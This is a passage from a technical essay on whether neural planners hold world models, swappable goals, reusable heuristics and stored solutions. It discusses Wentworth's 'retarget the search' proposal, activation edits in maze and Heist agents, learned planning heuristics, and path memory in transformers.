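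Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. They ask the agent to choose between exactly *r* and exactly *r* + 1 successes. For the turnstile and ten trials, an optimal agent first prefers the smaller number at *r* = 7, and the estimate is (7 + 0.5)/11, or about 0.68. For failure rates below one half, they prove that

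|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ).

With *n* = 10, the bound is 0.05 for an optimal agent and 0.08 for one with a failure rate of 0.1. It is tighter than the earlier bound for short chains, but its second term doesn't shrink as the chains get longer. The procedure also takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so it tests an agent against an environment the tester already understands rather than discovering an unknown one.

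### A world model without a search

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table could store "left" for *k* = 0 to 6 and "right" for *k* = 7 to 10. An observer would recover 0.7 from these 11 entries, although the table doesn't contain that number or compute any future state.

According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a table covering every goal would be impossibly large. A network of reasonable size therefore has to compute its answers, but it can do this without searching. For the turnstile goals, comparing *k*/10 with a stored 0.7 would be enough.

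The experiment accompanying the theorem doesn't settle how ordinary networks do it either. Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions and gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience in it. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked on average. With goals of depth 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only to 0.031.

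These agents, however, were built to plan with an explicit world model. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment fairly tests whether one can recover a world model from behaviour. It isn't evidence that a network trained without a built-in model would acquire one. The argument for that claim rests on the theorem, which applies only to agents that are general enough.

### The proposal to retarget the search

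The theorems assume that the agent accepts a goal but don't specify where the goal is inside it. If a network represented its goal separately, a researcher might be able to replace the goal directly. In 2022, Wentworth proposed aligning AI systems this way and called it "retargeting the search". The researcher would find the network's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, find its general-purpose search process, and connect that concept to the search process's goal input. This would fix a network that had learned the wrong goal in training, because the researcher would set the goal by hand.

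The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of the intended goal and a search process whose goal can be replaced. Wentworth acknowledged that either assumption could fail, and that someone would still have to choose a good goal. If the search calls itself on subproblems, its goal input keeps changing, so the researcher has to replace only the outermost call's goal and let the search set its own subgoals.

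### One activation in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find and move a goal inside a network. It studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position of an image. At each step, it receives a picture of the whole maze and returns probabilities for its next move.

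During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. The choice depended partly on the path length to the cheese, but apparently also on the straight-line distance, which shouldn't matter to a planner that accounts for the walls. The effect of straight-line distance was small, and Mini and colleagues are more cautious about it.

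About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the agent mainly, though not only, through the location of the cheese.

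They then set one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, located in one of these channels, to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place in the maze that corresponded to the changed activation. The walls were still in the input, and the agent found its way around them to the new target. In this limited sense, the network's goal can change while its information about the maze stays the same.

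To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with the one-channel edit and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. These are averages per step, not success rates. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3 per cent of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour.

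Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track its location. The edits were least effective for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier post on the same experiments, describes retargeting as reliable in the upper part of one maze but less reliable in the lower part, and shows another maze where it mostly fails. The edit still raised the probability of reaching a square at every distance from the corner path, but the agent's tendency to go to the corner worked against it.

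It isn't clear whether the 11 channels represent a goal or a perception. Mini and colleagues also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent largely ignore the cheese, often as if it were invisible, but adding the difference didn't make the agent pursue the cheese more strongly. Setting an activation to +5.5 may therefore be equivalent to adding a second piece of cheese to the image the agent sees. That is enough to redirect this agent, because its goal also comes from the image. A system that can see many things without pursuing them would need a further mechanism to select which one to pursue.

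### Choosing among several targets

In a follow-up experiment, researchers looked for such a mechanism in a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, that played Heist. In this game, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. When the researchers removed the locks so that the agent could go straight to any target, it still went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

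The same channels responded to all four targets, but at different levels. Adding the same number to every activation in a layer could change the agent's choice. With an offset of +4.8 in one of the later layers, the agent took the green key first 94 per cent of the time, and with −5.8 it took the red key first 52 per cent of the time. It was harder to make the agent take the gem first. The best result was 50 per cent, from an edit in the first layer, compared with 3 per cent in that later layer.

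The channels seem to use strongly negative values to mark the places the agent has yet to visit. These values rise towards zero as it collects the keys. When the researchers set them to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent always went to the fourth, whichever target was there, so the signal represents places more than kinds of object.

The Heist network therefore has something that selects between targets, and it mostly keeps its ability to navigate when the selection changes. But the researchers found the right offsets by trial and error, and could not predict which value would select which target. Some offsets may also work by imitating a later stage of the game. For example, a uniform shift might make the network behave as though the blue key were already gone, which is different from an input that specifies the green key as the goal.

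### Goals in an open-ended game

Both networks had tasks that involved a few visible targets and little else. Thomas Bush's *Searching for Goals* directly addresses Wentworth's proposal by examining an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and craft tools, so it has many possible goals and subgoals. It is a transformer with about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations, and it was trained for a billion steps.

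Bush trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several candidate goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observations, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make it obvious what it should do next. Steering the agent with the probe directions did not make it pursue other goals. Bush concludes that the agent doesn't represent these goals explicitly.

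The comparison with raw observations is weak evidence for this, because a probe on the raw picture of the maze could presumably locate the cheese too, yet the cheese channels do affect the agent's behaviour. The failure of steering is stronger evidence, but it applies only to the goals that Bush tested and to directions that a linear probe can find.

Changing the weights worked better. Bush further trained copies of the agent with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. He then transferred the most-changed weights from each copy to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task.

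This falls short of showing that the agent has a replaceable goal, because each new goal required 50 million more training steps to find which weights to change, and the resulting sets of weights were specific to particular goals. Bush thinks the agent has a collection of reflexes, such as a tendency to attack a nearby cow, and that the transfer strengthens some of them. He found no sign of long-term planning that could be directed toward an arbitrary goal, but he calls the results inconclusive on whether the weights evaluate goals in some other way.

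### Moving a target and setting a new kind of goal

These experiments support a modest version of Wentworth's second assumption. In the maze network and the Heist network, researchers could change where the agent goes without destroying its ability to get there. The experiments don't show that either network searches, because a set of rules for moving towards whatever the cheese channels mark would respond to the edit in the same way. They also provide no evidence about the first assumption, because the researchers picked out places and objects themselves, and none of the networks had a concept of human intentions that anyone could have used as a target.

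Moving a target is also a much narrower change than setting a new kind of goal. A raised value in a 16 × 16 grid can mark one of 256 places. There is no obvious way to use it to encode "visit every square in column B" or "reach the cheese without passing the corner", and nothing in training required the network to handle such goals. The agents in the theorems have to handle long chains of sub-goals with alternatives. Some networks are designed with a richer goal input, such as the task vectors of forward-backward representations, but in the maze and in Heist the researchers could use only the goal representations that training had happened to produce.

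Even a rich goal input might not be enough, because the rest of the planner may be adapted to the old goal. One objection to retargeting uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. Someone could set its search to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, but its position evaluation and tables of solved endgames are designed for winning. They would help little with the new goal, and the search would be much weaker without them. Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a usable estimate of the path length between any two squares.

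## Heuristics that serve many goals

A planner gains little from being able to accept a new goal if its heuristics only suit the old one. Wentworth suggests that a planner could avoid this problem either by having a general method for producing heuristics or by using heuristics that suit its environment and work for most goals there.

### Solving an easier problem first

He describes problem relaxation, in which the planner ignores some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution to guide its search on the full problem. In A*, the cost of the easier problem's solution serves as *h*, the estimate of the remaining cost.

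On the 25-square map, ignoring the wall gives the row-and-column count. If *x* is a square's column and *y* its row, both counted from 1 to 5, then

*h*(*n*, goal) = |*x*(*n*) − *x*(goal)| + |*y*(*n*) − *y*(goal)|.

If the map really has no wall, every estimate is exact. From A1 to E1, A* selects only the five squares of row 1. If the goal changes to A5, the same formula with new goal coordinates leads A* straight down column A. If the goal is E5, every square lies on some shortest route, so all 25 have a score *f* of 8. A* then selects nine squares if it breaks ties in favour of lower estimates, and possibly all 25 if it doesn't.

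With the wall back in place, the formula misleads A* on the way from A1 to E1, but A* still finds a shortest route because the estimate is never too high. A heuristic with this property is called admissible. An exact solution to a relaxed problem always gives an admissible estimate, since every plan that respects all the constraints is still allowed when some are removed. The shortest relaxed plan therefore can't be longer than the shortest real one.

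For heuristics that come from elsewhere, admissibility is hard to check directly, because the true remaining cost depends on every possible plan. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa et al., 2026) uses two simpler conditions. The estimate must be 0 at every goal state, and no action may lower it by more than the action costs. An estimate that ends at 0 and falls by at most the cost of each action can't have started above the cost of the whole plan. The row-and-column count meets both conditions, because each move changes it by exactly 1.

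Relaxation also works on problems that don't involve distance. Planning programs commonly describe a state as a set of facts, and an action by the facts it requires, adds and deletes. A widely used heuristic called FF ignores the deletions. Suppose the agent is on C5 and has to visit both A5 and E5. This takes six moves, two to reach one end of the row and four more to reach the other. If moving never deletes the agent's old position, the agent still counts as being on C5 when it sets out for the second square, so the relaxed problem takes only four moves. The same procedure produces estimates for loading trucks or running a lift, because it needs only the list of actions, the state and the goal.

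Deciding how much to ignore is difficult. A trivial relaxed problem gives no guidance, but one nearly as hard as the original takes too long to solve for every state. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026), a search without guidance solved 116 of 720 problems in the time allowed, and a search guided by the exact cost of the problem without deletions solved 214. FF, which solved 350, uses a relaxed plan that may not have the lowest cost, making it faster but no longer admissible.

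### What a network could learn

The simplest thing a network could learn is a heuristic for a single goal, such as a list of every square's distance from E1.

A goal-conditioned heuristic *h*(*s*, *g*) takes the goal as an input, as the row-and-column count does. A network that always works on the same map could learn a better one that gives the exact distance between every pair of squares, including the detour through the gap when they are on different sides of the wall. If A* breaks ties in favour of lower estimates, it then expands 12 squares on the way from A1 to E1, compared with at least 18 when it uses the row-and-column count.

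The better heuristic depends on the wall staying as it is. If a second gap opens in row 1, the trip from C2 to D2 takes three moves, but the heuristic's estimate is still seven. The squares on the way to the old gap all score 7, while C1, on the way to the new one, scores 9. A* therefore goes through the old gap and returns a seven-move route. The plain row-and-column count would still be admissible.

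A heuristic generator avoids this problem by taking the whole situation, including the walls, as its input. Leon Lang, commenting on Wentworth's post, described its signature as "problem in, heuristic out". The landmark method for road maps is an example, because running it on any map produces a new set of stored distances. A network could also do this job without producing a separate heuristic, if it computes a good estimate from the state, the goal and the map together, and this works for maps unlike those in training.

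### Why the environment might matter more than the goal

Wentworth claims that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not on the exact goal. For example, someone with a full calendar should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. This heuristic would be less useful to someone with plenty of time, but its usefulness hardly depends on what the time is for.

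One of his reasons is that most constraints come from the environment. Physical laws, human laws, money and the speed of travel constrain almost everything a person does. Very different goals also tend to be limited by the same few constraints, an instance of what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. If heuristics come from relaxing constraints, then goals that share constraints will also share heuristics.

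His other reason is that distant parts of the world affect each other only through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the remaining detail. Improving those quantities then helps with many goals. On the map, the wall has a similar effect to the noise. If an agent on the left has a goal on the right, all that matters about its position is its distance from C5, so getting closer to C5 is useful for all ten goals on the right.

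Pereira and colleagues describe a heuristic for a version of Sokoban in which each box has its own target square. One part of the heuristic counts the pushes needed to get each box to its target, ignoring the other boxes, and adds up the counts. Because each push moves only one box, the sum never overestimates the total number of pushes needed. The walls determine which pushes are possible, and the goal enters only as a list of target squares, so the same heuristic works when boxes are assigned to different squares.

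### Goals that need a different heuristic

The same heuristic fails if the rules allow any box on any target. Suppose two boxes are each on the square meant for the other. The puzzle needs at least two more pushes under the original rule. It is already solved under the new rule, but the heuristic still estimates at least two pushes. The board and the possible moves are the same, and only the form of the goal has changed.

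Wentworth's claim is therefore safest for goals of a similar type, which is how Lang read it. The heuristic *h*(*n*, goal) works for any goal square, but "visit every square in column B" has no single square to measure the distance to. A useful estimate would have to count the squares still to visit. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) introduces a learned heuristic for all the problems in a planning domain (a family of problems with the same actions and kinds of facts), but similarly, the problems have to share a common way of representing goals.

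Wentworth's reasons show that goal-agnostic heuristics are available in many environments, but not that training will favour them. A network that always has the same goal in training can rely on shortcuts that work only for that goal. In chess, learned preferences can override look-ahead.

### Learning a heuristic by searching with it

Earlier neural heuristics often worked on only one puzzle. In 2019, for example, DeepCubeA learned to guide a search on the Rubik's Cube. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026), Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner trained heuristics that work for different starting positions, goals and numbers of objects within a domain.

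Their method alternates between searching and learning. The search is weighted A*, which scores a state by *g* + *w·h*. Setting *w* above 1 (here, 2) makes the search rely more on the heuristic but gives up the guarantee of a shortest plan. The heuristic is a network that estimates, for each possible action, how many moves the agent will need to reach the goal if it takes that action first. These estimates are uninformative at first, but the search still solves some of the training problems. The network learns from what the search found, then guides the search on harder problems.

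For most actions, the network learns to predict one move plus its own lowest estimate for the next state. If the search has found a solution, this target can't exceed the number of moves the solution took. For example, if the network's estimates imply eight more moves but the search reached the goal in five, the target is five. Actions that lead to a dead end get a fixed penalty.

The network is a relational graph network, which represents each object by a list of 32 numbers. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange towers of blocks, the objects are the blocks, and facts such as "block 3 is on block 2" connect them. In each layer, the network updates each object's numbers using those of connected objects. The graph also includes the facts that the goal requires, so the network is goal-conditioned. The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of blocks.

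The network trained on Blocksworld problems with up to 29 blocks, and it solved all 90 test problems, which had up to 488 blocks and example solutions of up to 1,786 steps. At every step it took the action with the best estimate, without searching. It also solved every test problem in two other domains, Miconic (a lift that carries passengers) and Spanner (a worker who collects single-use spanners to tighten nuts).

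This is strong evidence that a trained network can handle new goals and much larger problems without look-ahead at run time. It is weaker evidence of planning, because a short rule solves every Blocksworld problem: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. The network may have learned a similar rule. Aichmüller and colleagues suspect that in Spanner, the network benefits from simply picking up every spanner along the way.

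Adding search made the results worse in some domains. In Blocksworld, weighted A* with the same network solved only 79 per cent of the test problems within a limit of 10,000 expansions or one hour. The large problems have a huge number of possible actions at each step. The network is also better at ranking the actions in one state than at comparing different states. If all its estimates in one state are too high by 20, the best action there still ranks first, but a search will wrongly expand other states instead.

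Search helped a great deal in puzzles of a fixed size. The network solved 681 of 1,000 four-box Sokoban puzzles by itself and all of them with weighted A*. The search needed 972 expansions on average, compared with 3,298 for an earlier learned heuristic that expanded states in batches of the same size. On The Witness, a puzzle about drawing lines through a grid, search raised the number solved from 667 to 1,000. In PushWorld, which resembles Sokoban but has objects with more complicated shapes, the network solved 93 of 200 test problems without search and all 200 with it.

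The method solved none of the 1,000 test puzzles in the 5 × 5 sliding-tile domain. The search never found a solution in training, so the network had no successful example to learn from. The method solved 24 per cent of problems in the Rovers domain and 61 per cent in Satellite, while LAMA, a conventional planner that needs no training, solved 79 and 100 per cent respectively. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute this gap to known limits on what such graph networks can tell apart.

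In the same weighted A* program, the learned heuristic solved more problems than FF in five of the ten domains and fewer in the other five. FF's relaxation-based heuristic, which had no training, is therefore still competitive with one trained for 12 hours on each domain.

### Transfer to new rules

This network can't generate heuristics for new domains, because it has a separate set of weights for each kind of fact, such as "on" or "clear". When Aichmüller and colleagues tested the PushWorld network on a harder set of 68 problems, they had to leave out five that used a kind of fact absent from training.

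*GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) gets around the problem of adapting to new rules by making the domain's rules part of the input. Its network receives the roles that facts and actions play, but not their names. Picking up a ball in one domain and letting a passenger into a lift in another can then look alike, because each makes a later delivery possible. The network outputs actions directly, so it is a policy and not a heuristic, but heuristics face the same problem.

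The network was trained on seven domains and tested on an eighth, with each of the eight left out in turn. On average, it solved 22.6 per cent of the large problems in the unfamiliar domain. Choosing at random among the possible actions solved 3.3 per cent, and a similar network that relied on the names solved none. In familiar domains, the network solved 58.3 per cent. It did worst when Logistics was the unfamiliar domain, solving 4 per cent. Loading a truck and loading an aeroplane have the same structure in Logistics, but often only one is useful.

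Much of this transfer depends on information that an ordinary program computed for the network. Without it, a version that already received the full rules solved only 0.6 per cent of problems. The added information includes which actions make others possible, which objects can currently achieve or undo something, and how many such links separate each type of action from the goal. This last number is a crude relaxation, because it ignores the particular objects and most of the conditions. The network could use it in unfamiliar domains without having to learn to compute it.

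Language models can write new heuristics as computer code. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a model a description of a domain, some example problems, and heuristics for other domains, and asked it for a heuristic in Python. Pereira and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics with proofs that they are admissible, and a separate program checked the proofs. The model succeeded in all 13 domains they tried. Three of these had not been public before, so it can't have remembered heuristics for them from public training data. In those three, a planner using the new heuristics solved 67 of 270 test problems, while Scorpion, a leading conventional planner, solved 51.

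This is the best evidence so far that a trained network can help generate heuristics for new problems. But the model worked for about 70 minutes on each domain, trying ten versions on average and running the planner to test them. The experiment doesn't show that anything similar happens within the network's activations when it solves a problem directly.

### Telling generation from reuse

A network could appear to generate heuristics when it only picks from a few it already has. Nathan Helm-Burger raised this possibility in the comments on Wentworth's post. He expects an agent that generates heuristics to do far better on new tasks than one that keeps reusing a handful, and he suggested designing a set of tests to tell them apart.

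Gestrin and Seipp's results show why this is hard. They had language models repeatedly rewrite a heuristic meant to work in any domain, and kept the versions that did well. The best one solved 368 of the 720 test problems, compared with 352 for the best of 19 existing heuristics. It was a variant of FF, although the models had started from a heuristic that gives no guidance and were not given a copy of FF. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised FF. Some of the other successful heuristics appear to be new.

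A convincing test therefore needs problems on which the familiar heuristics fail. Suppose a network has learned to find routes on many maps with different walls, and a new map has no walls but a portal that takes the agent from A1 to E5 in one move. B1 is six moves from E4 when counting rows and columns, but only three through the portal. A network that only reuses the old count will ignore the portal, while one that generates heuristics should take it into account for any pair of squares, without further training. The test problems also have to be large enough, because random moves can solve small ones. In Mangannavar and colleagues' experiment, random moves solved 99.7 per cent of the small problems in one domain.

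Good results on such a test would not show that the network relaxes problems internally. To investigate that, researchers could look for the relaxed cost in its activations. From A1 to E1 on the original map, the relaxed cost is 4 and the true cost is 12, so a probe can distinguish between them. If changing the activations that carry the relaxed cost also changed the network's route, that would suggest it uses relaxation to plan. Showing that it computes the estimate afresh would require the same result on maps with new rules, where the relaxed cost differs from anything the network could have stored in training.

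## Solutions stored in the weights

A stored answer to a subproblem lets the planner skip part of the search, whereas a heuristic only guides the search. Storing answers for reuse is called memoisation.

If a network runs dynamic programming on the 25-square map, the distances it reuses are in its activations and are useless for the next goal. Answers stored in the weights during training are available for every problem, but the network can't add to them after training.

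### Why shared subproblems are worth storing

On the map, 150 of the 600 pairs of squares require a trip from the left side of the wall to the right, and all 150 trips go through the gap. A planner could store the 14 routes to C5 from the other squares on the left, the move from C5 to D5, and the nine routes from D5 to the other squares on the right. It could combine these 24 pieces into a shortest route for any of the 150 trips, provided that it picks C5 as a subgoal. The move through the gap is the most useful piece because it is part of every trip, whereas the route from A1 to C5 is part of only ten.

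Wentworth expects stored solutions to speed up planning in any environment where very different goals run into the same few limits. But he doesn't count them as heuristics, because they mostly speed up the search without steering it.

Lucius Bushnaq disagreed in the comments. He sees both problem relaxation and stored solutions as cases of one general heuristic, looking for a closely related problem that is easy to solve. A relaxed problem is easy because it has fewer constraints, and a remembered one because its answer is already stored. Another commenter, Antoine de Scorraille, sided with Wentworth. He compared heuristics to lazy evaluation, a programming technique that computes a value only when needed, and stored solutions to memoisation.

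On this map, the answer seems to depend on how the planner uses what it has stored. Suppose it has stored the five-move route from D5 to E1. If a search from A1 reaches D5 and then adds this route to the end, the stored route saves work but doesn't affect where the search looked before reaching D5. But the planner could instead use the route's length. Adding 5 to a square's distance from D5 gives an estimate of the distance to E1 for every square on the left, which leads A* straight to the gap. The landmark distances used for road maps work in much the same way. For a trained network, it matters more whether a stored answer helps with goals that never came up in training.

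### Stored routes

Wang, Shen and colleagues (*ALPINE*, 2024) looked for stored routes in transformers trained to find paths through a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. Each training example gave a source node, a target node, and then a path from one to the other. The network learned to predict the next node, then had to write out paths for new pairs of nodes.

Two tables are enough for this task. The adjacency table has *A*(*i*, *k*) = 1 if there is an edge from node *i* to node *k*. The reachability table has *R*(*t*, *k*) = 1 if some path leads from *k* to the target *t*. At node *i*, the network can choose any *k* for which both entries are 1, and repeat this from each new node until it reaches *t*. Wang and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer can follow this procedure with an arbitrarily low failure rate if it represents each node with about as many numbers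 as there are nodes.

They then worked out what training would put into the tables. In a simplified one-layer transformer, the score of each candidate for the next node is a sum of two weights,

score(*k*) = *W*ᴹ(*i*, *k*) + *W*ⱽ(*t*, *k*),

where *i* is the current node and *t* the target. Gradient descent keeps lowering the first weight if the paths that pass through *i* never go on to *k*. If some path does, it raises the weight whenever it gets too low. *W*ᴹ therefore comes to hold the edges that appeared in training. By the same reasoning, *W*ⱽ comes to hold observed reachability, which means that *k* is recorded for the target *t* only if it appeared after the source node on some training path to *t*.

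Experiments with ordinary transformers matched this analysis well. In one-layer networks trained on graphs of 100 nodes, almost all the attention went to the target node, and the large entries in a matrix computed from the weights corresponded to the edges of the graph. Accuracy fell on larger graphs, of up to 500 nodes. Adding layers and attention heads, up to six of each, made little difference. The length of the list of numbers representing each node, which was 120 in these tests, had a larger effect on accuracy.

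A small example shows what such a network can't do. Four towns lie on a one-way road from A through B and C to D. The training data contain the paths A–B–C and C–D, which together cover the whole road. For the target C, the network has recorded B and C. For the target D, it has recorded only D, because C was the source of the only path to D.

Now the network has to get from A to D. B has a high score in the adjacency table but not in the reachability table. D has a high score in the reachability table, but no road leads there directly from A. No town scores well in both. If A also had a road to a dead end, the stored entries would not favor B over the dead end.

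One more training path, from a fifth town Z through B and C to D, would solve the problem. The weights would then record that B reaches D, and the network could produce A–B–C–D without ever having seen a trip from A to D. The weights therefore store more than a list of complete trips. The network can combine the known edge from A to B with the recorded fact that B reaches D, but it can't infer that A reaches D from "A reaches C" and "C reaches D".

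Wang and colleagues sorted their test pairs by how many such combinations they needed. In most cases, accuracy was much lower for pairs that required joining several training paths, even with six layers and six heads. Pairs that were reachable but not recorded as reachable had almost the same weights as pairs with no connection.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards a network for matching how often each node came next in the training data. In the four-town example, the only training step with the target D goes from C to D. Recording B for target D would also make B slightly more likely as the next town after C, which would raise the error. They suggest that more varied training paths, a different objective or changes to the architecture might help.

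On the 25-square map, a network needs some record of how close each square is to the goal. Even a complete reachability table would be of little use, because every square can reach every other. Every entry would be 1, so a network that relied on the table would move at random until it reached the goal.

### Stored geometry

A network can record how close nodes are by giving each one a position. A transformer represents each node by a list of numbers called its embedding, which can be read as a point in a high-dimensional space. If training placed the four towns in order along a line, with the dead end on the far side of A, D would be closer to B than to the dead end. The network could then pick the road from A to B without a stored entry for the trip from A to D.

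Transformers do sometimes arrange nodes like this, according to Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They contrast two ways to store the edges of a graph. In associative memory, the embeddings Φ are arbitrary and a separate matrix *W* holds the edges, so the score for going from *u* to *v* is

Φ(*u*) · *W*Φ(*v*),

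which is high only if the graph has an edge between them. In geometric memory, the score in the simplest case is

Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*),

and the embeddings are arranged so that this number reflects how closely *u* and *v* are connected over many steps, even if they never appeared together in training.

The main test was the path-star task. In the graph, many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node, and each ends in a leaf. The network learns the edges from examples that give one node and ask for a neighbour. It also has to write out the path from the centre to a given leaf. It trains on this second task with 75 per cent of the leaves and is tested on the rest, whose paths it has seen only as single edges.

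Only the first step away from the centre is difficult, because each node after that has just one way forward. To choose that step, a network that relied on associative memory would have to start from the leaf and look up each previous node in turn until it got back to the centre, all before producing any output. Learning to do this should also be very hard. The error hardly changes unless almost the whole chain of lookups is right, so gradient descent has no signal to follow.

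The networks still learned to choose the first step for unfamiliar leaves, with up to 100 per cent accuracy on graphs of 10,000 nodes and more, with paths of six to ten steps. Random guessing would have an accuracy of one divided by the number of paths. The networks succeeded even when the path-finding examples trained them only on the first step, with no feedback on the steps in between. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded.

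Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a leaf's embedding was closer to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths, which explains how the network finds the right first node. Suppose there are three paths and the network places the nodes of each one around its own direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart and all embeddings of length 1. For a leaf on the second path, the dot products with the three first nodes are about −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the network picks the node with the largest. Because all the nodes of a path have similar embeddings, the number of steps between the first node and the leaf makes no difference, and the network can make a single comparison instead of searching back through up to ten nodes.

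This structure also appeared in networks trained only on edges, with no path-finding examples. The edges of a graph also determine its longer connections. If a matrix holds the edges, raising it to the power ℓ counts the ℓ-step walks between every pair of nodes. Multiplying by the matrix only rescales certain patterns across the nodes, called eigenvectors. If it multiplies one pattern by 2 and another by 1, then after ten steps the first is 1,024 times stronger relative to the second. Long-range connections therefore depend mostly on the patterns with the largest factors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a very simple two-layer network keeps only a few of these patterns, even when it has room for all of them. They think something similar happens in transformers, mixed with some associative memory.

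The researchers don't know why larger networks end up with geometric memory instead of a lookup table. The networks have enough capacity for a table, since the same small networks could store the edges associatively when the researchers froze the embeddings. On a tiny path-star graph, associative memory also formed sooner, after two training steps compared with about 100 for the geometry. For graphs like these, the lookup table needs at most about twice as many bits as the geometry, and sometimes no more. Wentworth's premise that training favours compact solutions therefore explains little here, although training did end up with the more general form of storage.

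The result also shows that the limit in *ALPINE* doesn't apply to all transformers. In the path-star task, the networks connected nodes through up to ten edges that they had never seen together. The mathematical analysis in *ALPINE* kept the embeddings fixed, so they couldn't develop a geometry, and freezing the embeddings made the path-star networks fail as well. Fixed embeddings can't fully explain the limit, though, because Wang and colleagues also found it in ordinary transformers with trainable embeddings. Those networks saw only one-way paths, whereas training on each edge in both directions was important on large path-star graphs.

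A path-star graph suits geometric memory because finding the way takes only one decision. On the 25-square map, the embeddings would have to put the adjacent squares C1 and D1 far apart. If they were slightly too close, a network that always moved to the square nearest the goal could get stuck at the wall. In its simplest form, geometric memory also gives a link the same score in both directions, so it can't represent a one-way road. It is only approximate, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that it might produce links that don't exist. Their evidence comes from artificial graphs, and they describe results on similar reasoning in natural language as mixed.

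### Stored future occupancy

Routes and geometry both concern goals of the form "get to this node". Reinforcement learning has a way to store solutions for a wider class of goals, each specified by a reward for every state. This method stores how much time the agent will spend in each state and adds the rewards once the goal is known.

Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, set out how this works. For an agent that starts in state *s*, takes action *a* and then follows the policy π, the successor measure is

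*M*^π(*s*, *a*, *s*⁺) = the expected sum of γᵗ over all times *t* at which the agent is in state *s*⁺.

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later visits less weight. The value of an action is then

*Q*^π(*s*, *a*) = Σ *r*(*s*⁺) *M*^π(*s*, *a*, *s*⁺),

where the sum runs over all states *s*⁺ and *r* is the reward for being in each one.

Take a chain of three states in which state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 repeats for ever. There is only one action in each state, so *a* can be left out. With a discount of 0.5, an agent that starts in state 1 is there now (1), in state 2 after one step (0.5), and in state 3 from then on (0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5). The full table is:

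| Start | Time in state 1 | Time in state 2 | Time in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the goal is a reward of 1 in state 3, the values of the three states are the last column of *M*: 0.5, 1 and 2. If the reward is in state 2 instead, they are 0.5, 1 and 0. Combining a reward of 3 in state 2 with a penalty of 1 in state 3 gives values of 1, 2 and −2. The agent can use the same nine numbers for all these goals, and once *M* is known, it doesn't need to compute future states for any of them.

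*M* may not help with a new goal because it describes what happens under one particular policy. Suppose a network has stored *M* for a policy that always heads for E1 on the 25-square map, and the new goal is A5. Whichever way the agent first moves from D3, the old policy would then take it to E1 without visiting A5. All four moves therefore have a value of 0, so the stored table doesn't help the agent choose between them.

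With four moves available on each of 25 squares, there are about 10¹⁵ policies, too many to store a separate *M* for each. One compromise is to store *M*, or a summary of it, for a limited number of policies. The agent then calculates each policy's value under the new reward and takes the action with the highest value. This gets slower as the number of policies grows, and it can fail if none of them suits the new goal.

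### A task vector as the goal input

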